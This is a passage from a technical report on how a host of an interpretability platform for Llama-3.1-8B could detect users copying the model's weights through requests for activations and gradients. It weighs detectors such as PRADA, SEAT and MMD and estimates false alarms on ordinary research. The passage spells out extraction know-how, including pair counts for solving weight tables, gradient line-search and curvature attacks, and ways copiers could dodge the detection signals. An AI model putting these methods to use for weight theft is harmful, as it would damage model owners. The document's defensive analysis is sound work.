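| Batch size | Detection rate, worst to best | False positive rate, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 50 queries | 80.3% to 100% | 4.1% to 0% |
| 500 queries | 80.0% to 100% | 0% in every case |

In the same test, PRADA detected nothing with batches of 50, as expected, since it needs more than 100 distances to raise an alarm.

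A host would probably get worse results than FDINet reports. The host needs examples of suspicious queries to train the small network, and FDINet's examples came from other image collections. On three of the four tasks, two of the attacks used different images from the same collection as these examples. The face task is a fairer test because the detector and those two attacks used different collections, and FDINet still detected 93% of each attack with batches of 500.

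The honest queries also resembled the model's training data, which researchers' inputs often don't.

FDINet also looks for accounts that work together. It compares the distances from two accounts with a *t*-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, and treats the accounts as colluding if it finds no significant difference. This method was over 91% accurate in a simulation with 50,000 queries per account. With only a few hundred queries, a *t*-test often misses real differences, so FDINet would flag many pairs of unrelated researchers as colluding. It might also flag two members of the same research group, regardless of the amount of data.

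A later method, from *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the anchors with a multivariate Gaussian for each class and scores an account by how far its queries depart from those distributions.

Both methods depend on classes, which a language model doesn't have. A host could treat each possible next token as a class, but it would then need anchors for 128,256 classes. Running the MMD test on activations instead of sentence embeddings would be simpler. The model computes the activations anyway, and they might show differences that a general sentence encoder misses. But they would also shift with any new research topic, as the embeddings do.

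### What happened when CAP only watched

The closest thing to a test of coverage on language-model traffic involves CAP, a defence by Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026). Like B4B, CAP alters the model's answers, and it bases the changes on a coverage score. Liu and colleagues used the score alone as a detector for text queries. It flagged 1.9% of honest traffic and 21.4% of the attacks.

That false positive rate would be acceptable in many research programmes, but the detector missed nearly four attacks in five. A defence that adds noise can use a crude score, because slightly misjudging a user's coverage only makes the noise a bit too strong or too weak, whereas a detector needs a threshold for deciding which users to flag.

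In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues adapted CAP to windows of 1,500 queries. CAP detected 28.6% of windows made up entirely of attack queries when it flagged deviations only in the direction it was designed to catch. It detected all of them when it flagged deviations in either direction, but the false positive rate rose from 6.6% to 12.6%. If the expected direction is high coverage, as it is in B4B, about 70% of the attack windows had unusually low coverage, which may explain the earlier failure.

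This is probably because the attackers in this test sent fairly uniform queries to extract particular things, such as a model's medical knowledge, while the honest traffic mixed questions from many people. B4B's assumption that an attacker wants to copy the whole model doesn't hold for someone distilling one skill.

Liu and colleagues computed coverage from embeddings of the query text, so their result may not hold for a score based on the model's own activations. A host should still check for both unusually low and unusually high scores before assuming that copiers send widely varied queries.

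### Measuring coverage at each layer

A language model's host could keep a separate coverage score for each account at each layer. No published work seems to have tested this, but some problems are predictable.

The most serious problem with coverage is that it can't detect someone solving for the final table. 16-bit region codes define 65,536 regions. The copier needs only about 4,096 activations, so even if every one lands in a different region, coverage is 6.25%. An honest researcher who collects a million activations could easily reach more.

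Using fewer regions doesn't help. If *n* vectors fall at random into *B* regions, the expected coverage is about 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*B*). With 4,096 vectors and 4,096 regions, that is 63%, so an ordinary 4,096-token document could raise an alarm if its activations are spread widely across the regions. Coverage therefore depends more on region size than on what the user is doing.

The host can partly correct for this by comparing users who have received the same number of vectors. If trusted researchers typically reach 5% to 15% of the regions after 100,000 activations, a user who has reached 40% is worth investigating. That user may be matching vectors across the whole space or studying how the model handles 30 languages.

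A language model's activations often share a large common component. If that component is three times as long as the part that varies, each sign in the code will be the same for about 90% of vectors, and everyone's coverage will look low. Subtracting the average activation before computing the codes should fix this. The host has to calculate that average separately for each layer and recalibrate after every model update.

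Coverage means something different at the input to the first layer, where the best signal is the number of distinct tokens whose vectors the host has returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these vectors is the token's row in the model's input embedding table, regardless of the surrounding text, so requesting one copies 4,096 weights directly. A few long prompts that each list thousands of different tokens could copy the entire table, so it would be safer to block most such requests.

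### Rank fills up for honest users too

Since the final-table attack needs 4,096 independent activations, a host could track the rank of the activations each user has received. This would require keeping a running 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of about 67 MB for every layer and account.

But an honest user's rank rises in the same way. In a toy model with three-number activations, the activations for the four tokens of "The truth is the" would normally fill all three dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for one 5,000-token article could come close to filling all 4,096. Rank can't rise above the width, and at that point it is the same for a researcher who requested activations for one article as for someone who collected them for a billion tokens. An alarm at full rank would therefore flag nearly everyone who works with long documents.

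Low rank is somewhat reassuring. If every activation the user received lies in a 100-dimensional space, their pairs of activations and logits can determine the table only along those 100 directions. A researcher who studies short sentences might stay at that rank for weeks.

A host could also check how evenly the activations spread over the available directions. Ordinary text usually produces large variation in a few directions and very little in the rest, where the rounding of 16-bit numbers makes a copier's equations unreliable. The copier can compensate by searching for strange prompts that produce more variation in those directions, so an unusually even spread might indicate someone choosing prompts to solve equations. This is a guess, though, and the copier can avoid the signal by collecting more ordinary text instead.

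### Inputs and outputs of one block

A transformer layer, or block, contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. A user who has the vectors that enter and leave an MLP can train a replacement for it. Interpretability researchers do this when they train a transcoder, a replacement whose parts are easier to understand.

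Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear (its outputs aren't weighted sums of its inputs). They considered users who see only logits, but someone who sees the inputs and outputs of every block can copy the blocks one at a time, which is probably much easier than copying 32 of them together.

Recovering the weights of one MLP in Llama-3.1-8B exactly would take at least 43,008 input-output pairs, because the MLP has about 176 million weights and each pair supplies 4,096 numbers. A text roughly the length of a short novel would supply that many pairs. Training a good approximation could take many more, or fewer if the approximation only has to work on one kind of text. There seem to be no published measurements for a model of this kind.

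The problem gets worse if users can read values *inside* a block, as NNsight allows. Most of a block consists of multiplications by weight tables, with nonlinear operations between them. A user who can read both the input and the output of one multiplication can solve for its weights with the same simple algebra used for the final table. This takes as many input-output pairs as there are numbers in the input.

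| Multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B | Length of input | Length of output | Weights | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, one block | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| First half of the MLP, two tables | 4,096 | 14,336 each | 117 million | 4,096 |
| Last table of the MLP | 14,336 | 4,096 | 59 million | 14,336 |
| Final table | 4,096 | 128,256 | 525 million | 4,096 |

In principle, every intermediate value for about 15,000 varied tokens would determine most of the weights in all 32 blocks. Those values would take up roughly 60 GB, less than a quarter of what a researcher would receive by requesting every layer's activations for a million tokens. This is an algebraic argument, not a demonstrated attack. Rounding errors would add up, and some activations might not vary enough to solve for every weight. In the first block, for example, the attention step receives the same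 vector every time a token is repeated, so the copier would need at least 4,096 different tokens.

*Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* considers models whose owners keep some layers private and publish the rest. It proves that an infinitely deep transformer has a transition layer, and that keeping the layers before it private offers substantial resilience. It is uncertain whether something similar holds for models of ordinary depth and for activation requests, but if it does, a host should be stricter about pairs from early blocks.

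### A rule based on pairs

The algebra suggests that the host count, for each account and each multiplication in the model, the vectors for which it has returned both the input and the output. The host then compares this count with the length of the input. An account with 40 pairs across the final table has 1% of the pairs it needs to solve for the table, and an account with 3,000 has about 73%. For pairs on either side of a whole MLP, the host could compare the count with 43,008 until it has a better figure.

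The rule should count what leaves the server. Suppose an experiment reads 1,000 activations and their logits but returns only the average of each. The two averages still satisfy the same equations, so they count as one pair rather than 1,000. Researchers can therefore work with large datasets without coming near the limit. The host still has to count averages, though, because a user could collect 4,096 different pairs this way.

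A host could go further and block requests before the count reaches the limit. A copier with 1,000 pairs has only about a quarter of the equations needed for the final table, but those pairs might be enough to predict most logits quite accurately if ordinary text varies mainly along a few hundred directions.

This is easy to check on an open model. The host can collect 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,096 pairs from ordinary documents, fit a table to each set, and measure how well each table predicts the logits for new text. If 500 pairs already give a good copy, the limit must be much lower than the algebra implies, and some legitimate experiments that need both activations and full logits will exceed it. In that case, the host could return logits only for a short list of tokens that the researcher names in advance. Few researchers are likely to need logits for all 128,256 tokens, and those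 who do can explain why in their request.

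## Monitoring requests for gradients

Counting pairs of inputs and outputs covers the forward pass. The backward pass, which computes gradients, multiplies by the transposes of the same weight matrices, so gradients also contain information about the weights. How much they reveal depends on whether the user requests gradients with respect to inputs, activations or weights.

| Gradient with respect to | Numbers returned by Llama-3.1-8B | A research method that needs it |
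|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4,096 per token | Saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect an output |
| Activations | 4,096 per token and layer | Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many edits without running each one |
| Weights | Up to about 8 billion | GRADIEND, which looks for a change to the weights that alters one behaviour |

Tokens are discrete, so an input gradient for a language model describes small changes to a token's input vector, not to the text.

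*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) uses GRADIEND to study how language models choose German articles. GRADIEND trains a small network to compress weight gradients into a single number, so some legitimate projects need these gradients.

Weight gradients also contain activations. In the toy model, the gradient of the "truth" logit with respect to the final table is zero except in the "truth" row, which holds the last token's activation, (1, 2, −1). Similarly, for other multiplications, when only one token contributes, the weight gradient is the incoming activation multiplied by the gradient at the output. A host that returns weight gradients is therefore giving out activations, even if it refuses requests for them.

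### One gradient or four outputs

Suppose a linear model has three inputs:

*f*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + 4.

Someone who sees only outputs can recover it with four queries.

| Input | Output | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 4 | The constant is 4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 6 | The first weight is 6 − 4 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | The second weight is 3 − 4 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 7 | The third weight is 7 − 4 = 3 |

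Suppose a model computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + *b*. Its gradient with respect to the input is (2, −1, 3) everywhere, so one gradient gives all three weights, and one output then gives the constant *b*. For a linear model with *d* inputs, one gradient and one output are still enough, whereas copying the model from outputs alone takes *d* + 1 of them.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this saving on a one-layer digit classifier with 784 input pixels. Copying it took one gradient query, compared with 784 output queries. The classifier converts its weighted sum into a probability *f*, and this conversion multiplies the gradient by *f*(1 − *f*). A copier who also sees *f* can divide by that factor to recover the weights.

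### Finding neurons by searching along a line

The main theoretical result from Milli and colleagues is for networks with one layer of *h* ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. The whole network is

*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ* · *x*, 0),

where *Aᵢ* contains neuron *i*'s input weights and *wᵢ* is its output weight. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When one neuron switches, the gradient changes by exactly *wᵢAᵢ*, up to a sign.

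Suppose a model computes *f*(*x*) = 2 max(*x*₁, 0) + 3 max(*x*₂, 0). A copier picks a line, here the points (*t*, *t* − 1), and finds the leftmost change in the gradient by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

| Query | *t* | Gradient | Gap to the nearest earlier *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | (0, 0) | None |
| 2 | 4 | (2, 3) | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 3.5 |
| 4 | −1.25 | (0, 0) | 1.75 |
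| 5 | −0.375 | (0, 0) | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | (2, 0) | 0.4375 |

The last two gradients differ by (2, 0), which gives the weights of the *x*₁ neuron. The copier searches further right and finds the change from (2, 0) to (2, 3), which gives (0, 3) for the other neuron. It can't yet tell 2 max(*x*₁, 0) from 2 max(−*x*₁, 0), because both change the gradient by (2, 0). With another 2*h* outputs, it can resolve this ambiguity for every neuron.

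With high probability, this recovers a network that gives the same output as the original for every input. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of neurons *h*, as *h* log *h*, and does not depend on the input dimension *d*. An attack that uses only outputs needs roughly *d* times as many queries.

For larger image networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, sending ordinary images and training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients. Copying a small network for colour photographs this way took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output queries. Gradients helped very little when the target was a VGG11 network and the copy had a different design, ResNet-18. Averaging gradients over slightly altered versions of each image, as some saliency maps do, had practically no effect on the copying. Copying with ordinary images leaves no lines of queries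 in the log, so a detector that looks only for searches would miss it.

### What changes in a language model

The search algorithm assumes several things that aren't true of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Assumption | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| One layer of neurons | 32 blocks, each with attention, an MLP and normalization |
| Linearly independent *Aᵢ*, so no more neurons than inputs | 14,336 neurons and 4,096 inputs in each MLP |
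| Neurons that switch abruptly | Neurons that change smoothly |
| Inputs anywhere on a line | Tokens, unless users can upload vectors |
| Exact gradients | Usually 16-bit numbers |

Later attacks on ReLU networks have similar limits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, used gradients, hidden activations and some of the target's true weights to help reconstruct two image classifiers. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of images. The attack is ultimately meant for users who see only labels, though, so these results don't show the most that someone could do with gradients.

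Copiers can attack smooth neurons, which have no switching points, by measuring how the neurons' outputs curve. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked blocks with 64 inputs in small image transformers. They made 8,193 queries in tiny steps around one point and recovered the directions of the neurons' weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 (1 would be exact). Noise and rounding blocked the attack until the researchers changed the step size.

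Hasan and Vassilev used only outputs to estimate how the gradient changes in each direction, which a gradient endpoint would show more directly. For each output combination, 65 gradients would be enough: one at the chosen point and one after a step along each of the 64 inputs. Their 16 combinations would therefore take 16 × 65 = 1,040 gradients instead of 8,193 outputs. This figure is calculated, and nobody seems to have tried the method.

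In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) extended the idea to the kind of MLP that Llama uses. They recovered MLPs from a small Qwen model without gradients, for 128 of the 1,024 outputs, with a median error below 0.001%. Some of the MLPs took about 28 million queries, roughly 3,000 times the minimum of 9,216 that comes from counting equations. Median errors were between 0.3% and 4.6% when the targets ran in lower-precision arithmetic.

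Shi and Fu sent vectors directly into the MLP and read its outputs, so they stress that this isn't an attack on an ordinary interface. But a research platform provides the same access if it lets users overwrite an MLP's input and read its output.

### Other attacks that use explanations

*SoK* covers 13 studies that use explanations of a model's outputs to extract the model. One, the MEGEX attack by Miura and colleagues, uses gradients to generate images for training the copy. The copy reached 81% accuracy on small photographs after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an attack that estimated the gradients from outputs. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) copies graph neural networks by training the copy to match the target's explanations. These attacks suggest that processed explanations can also help someone copy a model, but neither was tested on a language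 model.

### Model-Guardian detects generated images

*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published detector by name, but it monitors image queries, not requests for gradients. It is designed to catch copiers who query an image classifier with generated pictures. The host passes each picture through a separate network and computes the gradient of that network's summed outputs with respect to the pixels. The gradient loses much of the picture's content but keeps traces of the generator. Three other classifiers process the gradient, and Model-Guardian flags the picture if any of them labels it fake.

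Yang and colleagues tested this on seven attacks that generate their own images. With batches of 50 queries to a classifier of small photographs, the method detected 97.3% to 99.6% of attack batches and flagged 0.1% to 0.6% of honest ones. On single images, converting them to gradients raised average detection from 72.5% to 94.9% and lowered false positives from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Model-Guardian can't stop several accounts from working together, and leave text to future work. Model-Guardian also relies on honest users sending real photographs. Interpretability researchers often use generated prompts, so a text version might flag their ordinary work.

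### What a log of gradient requests might show

A host could look for four signals inferred from the attacks. No published work appears to have tested any of them on a log of gradient requests, so their detection and false positive rates are unknown.

| Signal | Closest earlier detector | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on a line or separated by tiny steps | PRADA | Compare uploaded vectors, separately for each account, layer and token position |
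| Gradients that jump between nearby inputs | SEAT | Compare the returned gradients as well as the inputs |
| Many output targets | Coverage, as in B4B | Count target tokens instead of regions |
| Gradients that keep adding new directions | Coverage, or a count of rank | Compare with the number of targets the researcher needs |

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) notes that MMD, PRADA and SEAT observe only submitted queries. Three of these signals therefore need either the requested target or the returned gradient, which those detectors do not observe.

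Queries that lie on a line or differ by tiny steps are easiest to detect in uploaded vectors. Text can't be changed in such steps, so a copier has to overwrite an input vector or an activation to make these queries. Three vectors lie on a line when the two shorter distances between them add up to the longest. For unrelated vectors with 4,096 numbers, the two shorter distances usually add up to about twice the longest, so accidental lines should be very rare. Deliberate lines aren't always suspicious, because integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, also places inputs on a line.

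The host could then apply PRADA's distance test to the spacing between queries. In the search above, the gaps halve repeatedly from 7 to 0.4375, so their distribution doesn't resemble a bell curve. In a curvature attack, nearly every query can be one fixed step from an earlier query, which produces the kind of spike in distances that PRADA was designed to find. The host would have to drop PRADA's grouping by predicted class. If users can send only text, the test would probably do as badly as PRADA did on text queries.

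Shi and Fu's method also needs responses to a vector and its exact negative. The host can check for these pairs directly, but only among vectors that replace an MLP's whole input, because researchers often add and subtract the same vector to see how it changes a model's behaviour.

A jump in the gradient is more specific to copying ReLU networks. To detect one, the host can divide the change in the gradient between two inputs by the distance between them. If a neuron switches on or off between the inputs, this ratio keeps growing as they get closer, whereas in a smooth model it levels off. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that copiers of deeper networks need several switching points per neuron, because inactive neurons in earlier layers hide some of the weights. A log might therefore show repeated searches that end in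 similar jumps. I wouldn't build this check for a model with smooth activation functions.

Counting output targets is simpler and probably more useful. A gradient taken just before the final multiplication reveals the target's row of the final table, as it did for "truth" in the toy model, so a copier needs 128,256 targets to get the whole table of Llama-3.1-8B. The row is the same for every prompt, so the host should count targets across the whole account. It should also record weighted sums of logits, because the gradients of 128,256 independent sums also reveal the whole table.

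At that layer, the number of independent directions in the returned gradients can't exceed the number of independent targets. A researcher who studies "truth" and "lie" on a million prompts gets at most two directions, while the copier gets a new direction with almost every target, up to 4,096. This makes rank much more informative for gradients at that layer than for activations. At earlier layers the gradient depends on the prompt, so the rank of an honest researcher's gradients will rise as it does with activations.

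The host also needs to count pairs of gradients at the input and output of each multiplication. If the model multiplies an activation by a table *W*, the gradient at the input is *W*ᵀ (the same table with its rows and columns swapped) times the gradient at the output. Solving for *W* from these gradients takes as many pairs as there are numbers in the output. For the last table of an MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 pairs, whereas solving for it from activations takes 14,336.

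The host can count activation pairs and gradient pairs separately. Someone with half the required pairs of each kind still lacks a quarter of the information needed to solve for the table exactly, because some of the equations overlap. Either count can reach its limit first, so the host should set a warning level for each.

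## False alarms on ordinary interpretability work

Interpretability researchers will cross many of these warning levels without copying anything. Their standard methods need millions of activations, sets of near-identical prompts or gradients at points along a line, each of which resembles some form of extraction. Even without published tests on researchers' logs, a host can predict many of the false alarms by comparing what researchers usually request with what each detector measures.

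### What researchers request

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes the most data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used about 4.1 TB of activations, covering 500 million tokens at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used the same number of tokens with Qwen3-8B, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion with Qwen3.5-9B. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, took 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

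Other SAE projects use far less data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 5 million tokens per model. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, used only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens per language. The largest of these projects used about 50,000 times as many tokens as the smallest, so a host who knows only that a project involves SAE training can infer little about how much data to expect.

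Activation patching produces many requests but little data. A researcher who patches all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at each of 15 token positions runs the model 480 times for one pair of prompts, or 48,000 times for 100 pairs. If each run returns two logits, the 100-pair experiment yields about 192 kB. Training the 500-million-token SAE takes only about 2.5 times as many requests, at 4,096 tokens each.

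Probing means training a simple classifier on activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether a sentence is true. One probe usually needs one narrow dataset, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tested its features on 113 probing tasks. A researcher who worked through them in order would change topic with each task.

Gradient-guided red-teaming looks for prompts that make a model misbehave, using gradients to decide which words to change. A search with 500 rounds and 500 variants per round would send 250,000 versions of one prompt.

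The table gives the most likely false alarms. All the entries are predictions, not measurements.

| Workload | Predicted alarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAE training | Coverage, data volume | Varied text reaches most of the space |
| Transcoder training | Count of input-output pairs | It needs both sides of an MLP for a great many tokens |
| Activation patching with minimal pairs | PRADA, and SEAT in small windows | Every prompt has a near twin |
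| Integrated gradients | PRADA, and the check for inputs on a line | The inputs are evenly spaced along a line |
| Gradient-guided red-teaming | SEAT, MMD | Thousands of prompts differ by a word or two, and many are gibberish |
| Probing on one dataset | MMD, unusually low coverage | All the prompts share one topic |

Running every detector increases false alarms. If a host runs five detectors that each flag 1% of honest windows, and reviews any window that at least one of them flags, it could end up reviewing almost 5% of honest windows.

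Integrated gradients is probably the easiest of these workloads to recognise. The method averages gradients at evenly spaced points between a neutral input and the real one. If the two inputs are 10 apart and the researcher uses 50 steps, every point is 0.2 from the one before, so the distances PRADA measures spike at 0.2. A host can exempt evenly spaced points and still flag a search that halves the gap each time.

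### Minimal pairs and the distance test

A typical minimal pair is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The model should continue the first with "Mary" and the second with "John".

The distances between such prompts resemble those from the car approaching a road sign, which gave PRADA many false alarms. Suppose the first prompt in each pair is 10 away from anything the researcher has sent before, and its twin is 1 away from it. PRADA's list then fills up with 10s and 1s. For five of each, the earlier formula gives

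*W* = (9 × 1.2794)² / 202.5 ≈ 0.65,

where 9 is the difference between each large distance and each small one, 1.2794 is the sum of the five weights, and 202.5 is the sum of the squared deviations. The invented attack in the earlier example scored 0.66, so PRADA would find this experiment slightly more suspicious.

SEAT compares every prompt with every other one, so the twins matter less. Liu and colleagues set the cutoff in their text version so that about 1% of pairs of honest queries count as similar. In a window of 50 minimal pairs, the twins add 50 similar pairs out of 4,950, roughly doubling that share. In a window of 750, they add only 0.07 percentage points. SEAT would probably flag the larger window only if all the prompts also used the same sentence template, as they often do in this kind of research.

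The host can avoid most of these alarms by counting a patched pair as one query. The log records which run each inserted activation came from, so the host can identify the pairs. Merging all near-identical prompts instead would also hide copiers who send many rewordings of one prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders and coverage

B4B assumes that honest users stay in a small part of the vector space. People training a general-purpose SAE try to cover a large part of the space, because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives a formula for the chance of missing a feature. If the feature occurs in a fraction *p* of activations, a collection of *U* independent activations misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, a million activations miss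 it 37% of the time, and 5 million miss it 0.7% of the time. Activations from the same document are not independent, so a researcher may need more activations than the formula suggests.

With 16-bit region codes, 500 million activations average about 7,600 per region. A researcher who collected that many would probably reach nearly every region that ordinary text can reach. If the host added noise according to coverage, as B4B does, the activations could become useless for training long before that.

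Subtracting the average activation may not be enough for useful coverage scores. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations. They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that a model produces at certain tokens. Even after the subtraction, region codes for these activations may mostly reflect their position along that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token, so a host would probably have to remove the direction itself before computing the codes.

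The text that researchers use can cause false alarms too. In 12 of Liu and colleagues' 14 pairings, the attack queries come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on the same collection. They used whole documents, while the attackers built shorter queries from the articles, so a detector might score the two differently. But a host with few Wikipedia articles in its reference traffic would probably flag both.

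Some SAE projects also look like distillation. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models answer user prompts from public datasets, then trained SAEs on the activations from these conversations. Someone distilling a model would also start by collecting its answers to public prompts.

### Transcoders and copying a block

If *x* is an MLP's input, *y*(*x*) its output and *ŷ*(*x*) a transcoder's prediction of that output, training the transcoder minimizes the squared error

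‖*y*(*x*) − *ŷ*(*x*)‖².

Someone copying the MLP could collect the same vectors and minimize the same error as a researcher, but would probably train a network shaped like the original MLP. The researcher trains one with many features, only a few of which are active at once. Users train these networks on their own computers, so the host can't tell from the log which kind a user trained.

Training transcoders is ordinary research. McDougall and colleagues trained them for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained its own and lists public ones for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. If a transcoder needs as much data as a typical SAE, say 500 million tokens, the researcher would collect over 11,000 times the 43,008 input-output pairs that could in theory determine an MLP in Llama-3.1-8B.

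A researcher can also collect these pairs without requesting any MLP inputs. A transformer adds each MLP's output to the vector from before the MLP. If the output is (2, −1) and the vector after the addition is (5, 1), the vector before it was (3, 2). McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on both the MLP outputs and the vectors after the addition. Anyone who collects both for the same tokens can subtract one from the other, then apply an easily reproduced rescaling step to get the MLP's input. A host that counts pairs should include those a user could derive this way.

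An alarm about transcoder training is false only because the researcher means no harm. The host has still sent out enough information to copy the block, and a thief who broke into the researcher's computer could use that information. The host therefore has to decide whether to allow the project, and better detection won't make that decision easier.

Training the transcoder on the host's server would reduce the risk, because the researcher would never receive the exact input-output pairs needed to solve for the MLP's original weights. For 500 million tokens, those pairs take up about 8.2 TB for one MLP. A finished transcoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million weights, or 268 MB. It is still an approximate copy of the MLP, which has 176 million weights. A developer that doesn't want approximate copies of every block to leave its servers could limit how many layers each project covers.

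### How many alarms to expect

Suppose a programme has 200 researchers, two of whom are copying the model. Each researcher produces one window of logs a week for a year, and the detector flags every window from the two copiers. The honest researchers produce 198 × 52 = 10,296 windows, and the copiers produce 2 × 52 = 104.

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
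|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (MMD in Liu and colleagues' test) | 31 | 104 | 77% |
| 10% (a rough guess for a new programme) | 1,030 | 104 | 9% |
| 14.2% (Mahalanobis distance in the same test) | 1,462 | 104 | 7% |

At two hours per review, reviewing the false alarms would take 62 hours a year at the lowest rate and more than 2,900 at the highest, which is full-time work for one or two people.

Even the 77% figure is too favorable, because the 104 true alarms concern only two people. If the host removed both copiers after their first alarms, there would be two true alarms in the year and still about 31 false ones.

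### Why the same projects would keep raising alarms

A false positive usually has a cause, such as an unusual dataset or method, that is still there the next week, so the same researcher is flagged again. The 31 false alarms would be tolerable if they fell at random, since most of the people affected would be flagged only once. But one researcher flagged every week accounts for 52 false alarms a year, or 0.5% of all honest windows. A detector with a 0.5% false positive rate might therefore make the programme unusable for one honest researcher while working well for the other 197. At a rate of 14.2%, the false alarms could come from 28 researchers flagged every week.

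Liu and colleagues' results offer some support for this. The false positive rate for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0% on hate-speech posts to 36% on one set of reading questions. They compared datasets rather than researchers, but a researcher who works on one dataset for months would face roughly that dataset's rate.

Researchers with new methods or unusual subjects are the most likely to suffer from false alarms, and theirs is presumably the work a research programme most wants to support. They may switch to more ordinary projects to avoid being flagged. A host should therefore publish its false positive rate for each research method and the share of honest researchers it flags at least once in a given year.

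Clustering reduces the work of reviewing alarms. Once a reviewer understands why a project is unusual, the host can stop opening a new case each week for the same pattern, as long as the project doesn't change. Fifty-two weekly alarms then require only one full review and a few brief checks.

### Three ways to reduce false alarms

A host could compare each project with others that use the same method. An SAE project that covers nearly the whole space would look normal among other SAE projects, even though it would look unusual among activation patching projects. But this divides a small group of researchers into even smaller ones. If only five people use a method and the host sets the threshold at their highest score, a new honest researcher has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding it. The approach therefore suits common methods but does little for unusual projects, which need it most.

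A declared research plan works even when nobody else is doing anything similar. Before starting, the researcher lists the layers, endpoints, datasets and approximate number of tokens, and the host compares the log with that list. The following invented example is set five weeks into an SAE project on Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Declared | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 | 19 |
| Text | The Pile, a public collection | The Pile |
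| Activations | 500 million tokens over eight weeks | 310 million |
| Logits | None | All 128,256 for each of 6,000 tokens |
| Edits | None | Uploaded vectors at layer 19 |

The 310 million activations might set off a coverage alarm, but they match the plan. The logits and uploaded vectors don't match it, and 6,000 full sets of logits could be enough for the attack on the final weight table. By checking the plan, the reviewer can see that the logits and vectors need an explanation.

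Plans have to be easy to change, because research rarely goes as expected. Delisle and Tan mainly studied middle layers, but also checked the final layer of one model and repeated some measurements without the first token. If a host treated every departure from the plan as suspicious, it would discourage checks like these. The host could accept small changes automatically and ask for approval only when a change adds an endpoint or brings the project near a limit on pairs. The plan needs the same protection as the log. A dishonest researcher can write a convincing plan, but has to stay within it to avoid attention.

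Volume allowances limit the data for each kind of project. SAE researchers can often use less data than they request, because they can train on the same activations repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on a total of 1.28 billion tokens while varying how many were unique. The table gives the smallest collection they tested that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, which is the fraction of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

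| Features in the SAE | Unique activations needed | Size at Llama-3.1-8B's width |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 164 GB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 328 GB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 655 GB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.3 TB |

Collecting 1.28 billion unique activations would take 10.5 TB. A host could start with twice the amounts in the table, since the number of activations needed depends on the text. Trained on a total of 640 million tokens, the SAE with 32,000 features needed 40 million unique activations from Python code but 80 million from mathematical text. Researchers who study rare features may have good reasons to ask for more.

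These allowances would save storage and make extreme requests stand out. But even the smallest allowance is thousands of times what someone needs to solve for the final table, so the host would still have to limit input-output pairs.

Declared plans seem to be the best main remedy for false alarms, with volume allowances as the plan's default values. Comparing projects that use the same method becomes useful once the method has several dozen users.

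### Reviewing an alarm

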